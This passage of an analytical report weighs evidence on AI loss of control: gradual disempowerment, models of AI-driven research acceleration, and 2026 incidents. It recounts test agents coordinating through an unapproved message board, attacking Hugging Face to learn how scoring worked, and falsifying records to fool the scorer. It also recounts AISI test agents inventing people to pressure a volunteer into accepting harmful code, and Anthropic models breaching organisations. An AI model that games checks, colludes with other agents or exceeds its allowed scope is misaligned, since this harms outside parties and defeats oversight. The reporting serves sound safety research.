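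Specialists don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Centralisation of power came next with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities in AI systems got 21.6%.

A government that agreed with the industry's critics would spend any additional money on enforcement. It would give people a right to challenge automated decisions about their jobs or benefits, make companies pay for harm their systems cause, and use competition law against the largest firms. Several of these measures would also help if the catastrophic warnings were right, since a company liable for a small escape by an AI system has a reason to prevent a large one. The two agendas compete for time and staff more than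 they contradict each other.

### Losing control with nobody to blame

Another expert in the survey thought the top misconception about catastrophe was that it must come from rogue AI, when it could come from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view and is the main account of gradual loss of control. In that account, control can be lost without any AI disobeying.

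"Gradual Disempowerment" starts with the question of why governments, markets and culture serve people as well as they do. It argues that people control these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. The systems also need people to work in them, so they can't neglect people too badly for too long. This second reason is easy to overlook because the need has never been absent.

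In a market, people earn wages by making things and spend those wages on what they want. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A city gets its morning coffee even if nobody cares whether the customers are happy, because farmers, drivers and baristas want their money. The customers have money because they do useful work too.

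If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and, in time, the influence their spending had over what companies make. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, while the workers' share falls to 10%. They now earn 100 units, so they are richer, but their wages can direct only a tenth of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising pay would not disprove the theory.

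States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing taxpayers has a reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later. A government funded by oil can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore nearly everyone else. Income from AI could have the same effect. Human police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating them would remove that older protection.

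Culture depends on human survival because an idea spreads only if people pass it on, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep a harmful idea going without human believers. The paper gives an example that has been harmless so far. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes manipulative character called Sydney. News stories about Sydney went into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting are enough to make models from other companies take on the same character.

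Several ordinary pressures would gradually reduce this dependence on people. Competition already discourages companies from having a person approve every decision. A trained model can be copied in minutes, while a skilled worker takes years to train. Employers must pay social contributions and the minimum wage for people but not for software. If students avoid a profession because they think AI will soon take it over, the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to use AI.

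Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to rescue a failing one shifts the burden to the healthy one. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them.

### How strong the link to labour is

Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. This is a difficulty for the account, because it suggests deliberate control can survive without labour, at least for a minority. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners are safe because the state still relies on their working children. Norway is also a difficulty, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil arrived, and it still depends on its citizens' work. Both examples suggest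 that the effect isn't automatic and that it matters which institutions are in place before the money comes.

People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample, since it held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to factory owners. The example shows that wealth does little to protect influence during rapid change, but it doesn't show that machines would take power, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

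*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises an assumption shared by several gradual scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. AI needs chip factories, power grids and a great deal of investment, and a society whose economy and government were failing might not sustain them. That could stop the process early, though the collapse would itself be harmful.

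The theory also depends on AI replacing most human labour, which hasn't happened. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, that may take decades. Governments would have time to respond, but the pressures would remain, and without a dramatic moment it would be easy to put off a response.

Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments start by tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, how many major company decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI's ownership of property. Under such an oversight requirement, a welfare office would keep enough staff to notice and refuse an unjust instruction, even if AI handled most claims well. The Institute's proposed standards on monitoring and transparency within AI companies would not cover much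 of this, because each system could pass its tests while people's influence continued to shrink.

Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to tax AI revenue more heavily is harder to reconcile with the rest of their argument, since it would make the state dependent on AI for its income, as an oil state depends on oil. They also suggest using the money to subsidise human work, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. The more a limit reduces profits, the harder companies will try to get round it, and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

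## Would AI that does AI research keep speeding itself up?

Christiano's case for a rapid loss of control starts with AI speeding up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue the opposing case, acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that AI already helps its developers. The disagreement is about whether this help compounds, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner, or whether harder problems and scarce computing power offset it.

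### The race between effort and difficulty

Economists describe this race with a standard equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R^a

S is the level of AI software, and R is research effort. S doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the computing power. The left-hand side is how fast S rises.

The number a measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If a is 0.7, it raises the speed by only about 62%, because some of the added researchers duplicate work or have to wait for others' results. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a team of fixed size can keep doubling S at regular intervals forever. The higher b is, the longer the same team needs for each new doubling, because it has already made the easy improvements.

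While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to S, because doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a−b), so each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Researchers call a/b the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and progress accelerates when it exceeds 1.

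For illustration, let a be 0.7 and let the first doubling take 4 months.

| Doubling | Months if b = 0.5 (returns of 1.4) | Months if b = 1 (returns of 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Fifth | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| All five | about 15 | about 32 |

After two doublings, the two cases are less than a month and a half apart, so someone with imperfect measurements might not be able to tell which one was happening. But the next five doublings take under 8 months if b is 0.5 and about seven and a half years if b is 1. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

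Taken literally, the faster case fits infinitely many doublings into 31 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because each round of AI improving AI takes time. Growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shortened rapidly towards zero, and large training runs can now take three months or more. But Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time, so very fast change is still possible.

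### What past research suggests about the returns

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) makes the fullest case that the returns exceed 1. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI methods, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

The paper relies on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of the returns range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

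This calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that computing power and data never run short. The estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90% likely extends below 1, to about 0.7 in one and 0.4 in the other.

They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which leaves out people whose useful work was in a neighbouring subfield. Computing power also grew fast over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The average value of *a*, 1.40, may be a sign of this. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which would be surprising in a field where people often duplicate each other's work.

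Other errors could make the estimated returns too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which have mattered a great deal recently. They also treat a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, but one brilliant researcher may be able to do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

### When researchers are plentiful and computers are not

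Automation could supply the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If a day's work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the total would be between 2 million and 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

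Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If millions of AI systems doing research had to share the same computers, most of them might spend their time waiting.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well research labour can replace computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so researchers could make up for scarce computing power by choosing better experiments. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. Whitfill and Wu say their data on computing and wages are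 limited.

Which model is right depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in a very large model. Researchers can already predict some of this from tiny models. But one estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper suggests that some improvements help much more at large scale. In that estimate, training efficiency grows each year by a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for frontier models. More efficient software would not remove the bottleneck by itself. If experiments have to grow in step with frontier models, both would need less computing power by the same proportion, so experiments would take up as large a share of the computers as before.

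Companies can also buy more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this second loop, in which better AI raises economic output, which pays for more research. The paper finds that the two loops together can produce explosive growth. But the second loop is slower, because chip factories and data centres take years to build and people can object to them. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *Economist* figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

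Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speedup. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research a company could do with unlimited computing power if people still had to do some of the work. If 90% of tasks are automated and no task can stand in for another, the limit is 10 times what the human staff could do alone. Automating 99% raises it to 100 times. The limits are much higher if tasks can partly stand in for one another. With a middling degree of substitution, they are 100 and 10,000 times.

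The same thing can happen inside the technology. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. The total computing power needed falls by about half, then stops falling until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

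Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. In mathematics and programming, models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and much of AI research is like that. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI could therefore improve very fast at making AI more efficient but more slowly at most other jobs, which would partly support Reed's argument about the supply of problems.

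### How much of the research AI can do

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. It measures how long a task can be, in skilled people's working time, for a model to complete it, usually with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months at first, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues tentatively say that if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months.

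In May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could estimate the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". When a model passes nearly every task, the test can't show how much more it could do, so these measurements can't show whether the faster trend continued through 2026.

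Tests also differ from ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test designers prefer tasks with a clear right answer, whereas real research is messier. In September he read OpenAI's chart of its own research tasks as flat. By November he had newer data, and wrote that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. This is good evidence against simply extending METR's line, because it comes from real work at a leading company. However, it covers only a few months, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail.

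OpenAI sounds more optimistic about the same research. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February to about $600 in late August. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can be useful without being able to run a research programme on its own.

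Anthropic's index, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, has a similar problem. Claude models made the ratings, so any bias in their judgement affects the result. The share also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the remaining 74%.

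Outsiders have also run a few tests. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. The agents failed at judging what makes good research, a skill that is harder to test than programming. Two cases can't establish a general rule, though, and stronger models have come out since.

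The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test that used a task with a much clearer score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that people needed 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions.

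They had started from a version that people had already improved many times, which may explain part of the result. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot looks very productive on a neglected tree but finds little on one that people have already picked. A company that first uses agents on its neglected problems could therefore see a burst of progress that it can't repeat until it has better agents.

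Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to develop research judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers about half the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the test measures the kind of judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' studies seemed to lack.

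### Has the pace already changed?

All of these tests measure parts of research, but the question for the loop is whether new models are improving faster than before. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It had found no sustained doubling of pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, putting the central estimate just below 2 and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

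METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The team studied test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also interviewed about 15 employees.

The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the reason. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In a separate review of Anthropic's August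 document, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, because outsiders drew their own conclusions from the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. But the "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Lorica notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tests mostly have clear answers, so the acceleration may be of the narrow kind. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder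 Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because details of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too.

A single increase in pace is also different from an explosion. If Anthropic's progress doubled in speed once and stayed there, it would reach any given point in half the time but would not keep accelerating. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. They do make a single jump harder to believe, but they cover only a few months, and the example at the start of this section shows that two very different futures can look almost the same early on.

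METR also found that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress had only about doubled. This may be partly because the newest model arrived late in the period. If the employees are roughly right, something other than their time, such as computing power or harder problems, is probably holding research back, and making them still more productive would achieve less than expected. If they are exaggerating, as people often do in such surveys, then such surveys are weak evidence of how strong the loop is. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

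### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. In the standard model, AI does all the research, so doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles research effort. Today AI does only part of the research, so a doubling raises effort by less, and they wanted to know how much less.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many test scores. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the returns to research effort at 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The loop then sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

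To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were saying that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is a little over half of what the loop needs to keep speeding itself up.

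Cunningham and colleagues think "four times" is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR gave answers of 1.4 to 2 times. In the same calculation, those answers would give the loop only about 14% to 28% of the necessary strength. That is fairly close to Naam's September estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The calculations differ mainly in how much they assume AI helps, which nobody has measured well.

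These figures are also averages over a period when AI was improving quickly, so the loop may be stronger now. The employees who reported becoming 12 times as productive in the autumn had reported about half that with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is no more than four points ahead of Mythos 5, a doubling of research effort would clear the 15% threshold. But the employees were describing how fast they work, and total research effort rises by less because it also depends on computing power.

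Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises two further arguments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each step of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies with a version of Christiano's argument from mathematics, that a long record of weak results can end suddenly. Garicano and Imas's evidence bears more directly on b, but it comes from a time when people still did most of the research.

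The September paper, which has 22 authors, is more cautious than its title might suggest. It concludes that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It finds a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence, but describes that evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, it accepts that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but says newer systems are probably approaching it. It recommends that governments get a clear view of what is happening inside AI companies, find ways to steer or limit an explosion, and prepare for its effects.

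The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems, since the second relies partly on the first. Whitfill also helped write the estimates of the returns, the study of computing power and the calculation of the loop's strength. He and Cunningham described the calculation as a very loose first draft in a July note for METR (2026). They considered several ways an acceleration might slow and stop, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

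On this evidence, AI is probably making AI research faster, at least at Anthropic, but the feedback loop has probably not been strong enough to sustain itself. This is evidence against the claim that an intelligence explosion has already begun. It is only weak evidence that one won't begin in 2027, because the gap between the loop's strength and the threshold for sustaining itself is no bigger than the errors in measuring it.

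### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would randomly give researchers either a company's newest model or the previous one, then compare how much progress they make on real projects. That would directly measure the figure that Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate from surveys. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says the main gap in the evidence is that current tests measure parts of the loop, but not how an AI that is better at research changes the productivity of later AI development.

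Companies could test the computing bottleneck in a similar way, by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive and suggest varying the number of AI agents instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing, a software-only explosion would be very unlikely.

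Developers would also need to publish how quickly their models improved over several generations, including unreleased ones, and how much computing power went into each. If doubling times kept getting shorter while computing power grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's first premise. One jump followed by a steady pace would support Naam's view.

Finally, companies could say how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure is almost impossible to interpret without the share itself. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would mean that agents still used little of the computing, while growth from 0.5% to 50% would mean that OpenAI had already committed half of it to them.

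## Do the incidents of 2026 show control being lost?

An AI that improves quickly is less dangerous if people can keep it within limits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that AI had gone beyond those limits during tests and acted against real computer systems or people. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures within weeks of OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

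### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began a round of hacking tests called ExploitGym, in which tens of thousands of agents had to break into practice programs and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open internet access. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do.

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 11 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. OpenAI says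 its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It ended the attack two days later with help from an openly available Chinese model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing whose agents had attacked it, The Record reported, and told the public on 16 July. Luck may also have helped, since a large share of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

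OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert the day before about agents inside its own network. It had missed earlier chances. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed an internal service, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

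Containment also took more than a week. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, cut network connections and began to rebuild the affected computers. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

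### What the agents were after

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and stealing the answers seems to have been a less important goal.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the test's target programs. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. They did not use this method because they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to learn how to fool the check they expected. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they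 could have handed in the answers and passed.

While working, agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they generally tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The investigators found little sign of a plan against people. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Agents deliberately put false entries in at least 96 of the records, but all of these were small, obvious tests, and the aim was to fool the scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a record altered to mislead a machine will also mislead a person who relies on it.

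Some agents agreed to end their own runs early so that others could learn from the result. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only "if you accept permadeath". This shows that a group of agents can pursue an aim that outlasts any of its members, so switching off a few of them might achieve little. It doesn't fit the common fear that an AI will resist being switched off to survive.

When Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. None of the agents in METR's examples treated the company as an enemy.

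METR's account has several weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions the investigation would cover, and it could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they stand by their conclusions. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they had to rely on AI agents to sort it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully explain why they acted.

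The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says it trained the main research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that some of the training happened while agents were already using an unapproved message board. This fits Christiano's argument about training but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published a comparison with a similar model trained without the board.

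### The Institute's test and Anthropic's disclosure

AISI found a similar problem in its own research, four months before its directors wrote to the prime minister. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test that affected, or were meant to affect, real people and organisations.

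In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a free software project that the public uses. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour.

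AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed.

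Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Nine in 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, even in this test.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three models, including Mythos 5, broke into three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly, some as early as April. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 systems.

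Such incidents were probably not a stunt to show off the developers' products, though Out-Law reports that some commentators asked whether they were. Hugging Face reported a crime before anyone had linked it to OpenAI, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

### How far each case went

The next table grades the cases against the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

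| Case | What boundary did agents cross? | Did anyone intend it? | Did people regain control? | At what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The isolation of the test, then the security of both companies | No | Yes, though OpenAI was still finding versions to shut down nine days after making the link | Rebuilt systems and a family of research models withdrawn |
| Anthropic and three organisations | The security of the three organisations | No | Apparently | Unclear |
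| AISI's test | The scope of the task, but not the isolation of AISI's other systems | No, although the internet access was deliberate | Yes, about an hour after discovery | Stopped tests and a clean-up of what the agents had left online |

None of these cases meets the full definition. The Hugging Face attack comes closest, because for several days nobody was directing or restraining the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them, since they were running on its computers, but it didn't know it needed to. The agents were out of control during that time, but OpenAI could still regain control once it noticed what they were doing.

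All three cases are probably "deviations", the mildest grade on Stix and colleagues' scale. The Hugging Face attack is near the top of that grade. It was more serious than the Kiro outage because the agents kept finding new routes after OpenAI had closed the old ones.

OpenAI and AISI had turned safeguards off. METR thinks the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face, so these cases are weak evidence about the products the public uses. They are better evidence about AI companies, which run their newest models without all the usual protections before anyone else has access. Christiano's takeover scenario also starts inside a company.

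### An early stage of a takeover?

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack differed from a takeover attempt mainly because the AI involved did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He describes the events of the past few months as roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad happens.

This reading has the advantage of relying on what agents did to real systems. It also fits METR's finding about motive. The agents attacked a company in an attempt to pass a test that the company had no part in setting. A stronger group of agents could do far more damage in the same way without malice toward anyone.

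But the two missing steps are a large part of what defines a takeover. Judging the danger from these incidents would require knowing how often agents that cheat on a test would go on to resist the people who try to stop them. Nobody knows this, and METR's investigation did not examine whether these agents would have done anything worse.

### How strong the research evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) takes a more cautious approach. The review concentrates on AI that seeks power and resists correction, and leaves out gradual loss of control.

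From earlier work on how control might be lost, they drew up a list of eight properties that would make it more likely. They then chose 19 studies that had tested AI for these properties. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 assessments in all. Three of the reviewers independently considered three questions about each:

- Does the test really measure the property? A model that recognises a test may only have seen the questions during training.
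- Does it cover the whole property? Success at programming does not show that a model can act independently in other fields.
- Would the result hold outside the experiment?

For each question, the reviewers marked the study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". If most of the marks were "proceed with caution", the evidence made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result counted for or against it. "Highly plausible" and "highly implausible" required at least two marks of "reasonable". The reviewers then combined the studies of each property into one verdict.

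| Property | What it means | Studies for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
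| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get what it wants | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

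Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to grade the evidence. It does not mean "unlikely", and they give no probability for loss of control. A property gets this verdict when the results mostly point towards it but the tests have serious limits. The most common limit was realism, since none of the 25 assessments received a "reasonable" rating for whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

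The verdicts also depend on how strict the reviewers are. When Uuk and colleagues worked out the effect of stricter marking, only strategic deception stayed "weakly plausible", and most of the other properties became "speculative". With more generous marking, agency and strategic deception rose to "highly plausible".

Three of the six reviewers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers also prioritised influential studies, which probably favoured striking results. Both facts might make the evidence look stronger, yet the verdicts are modest.

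### What the incidents add

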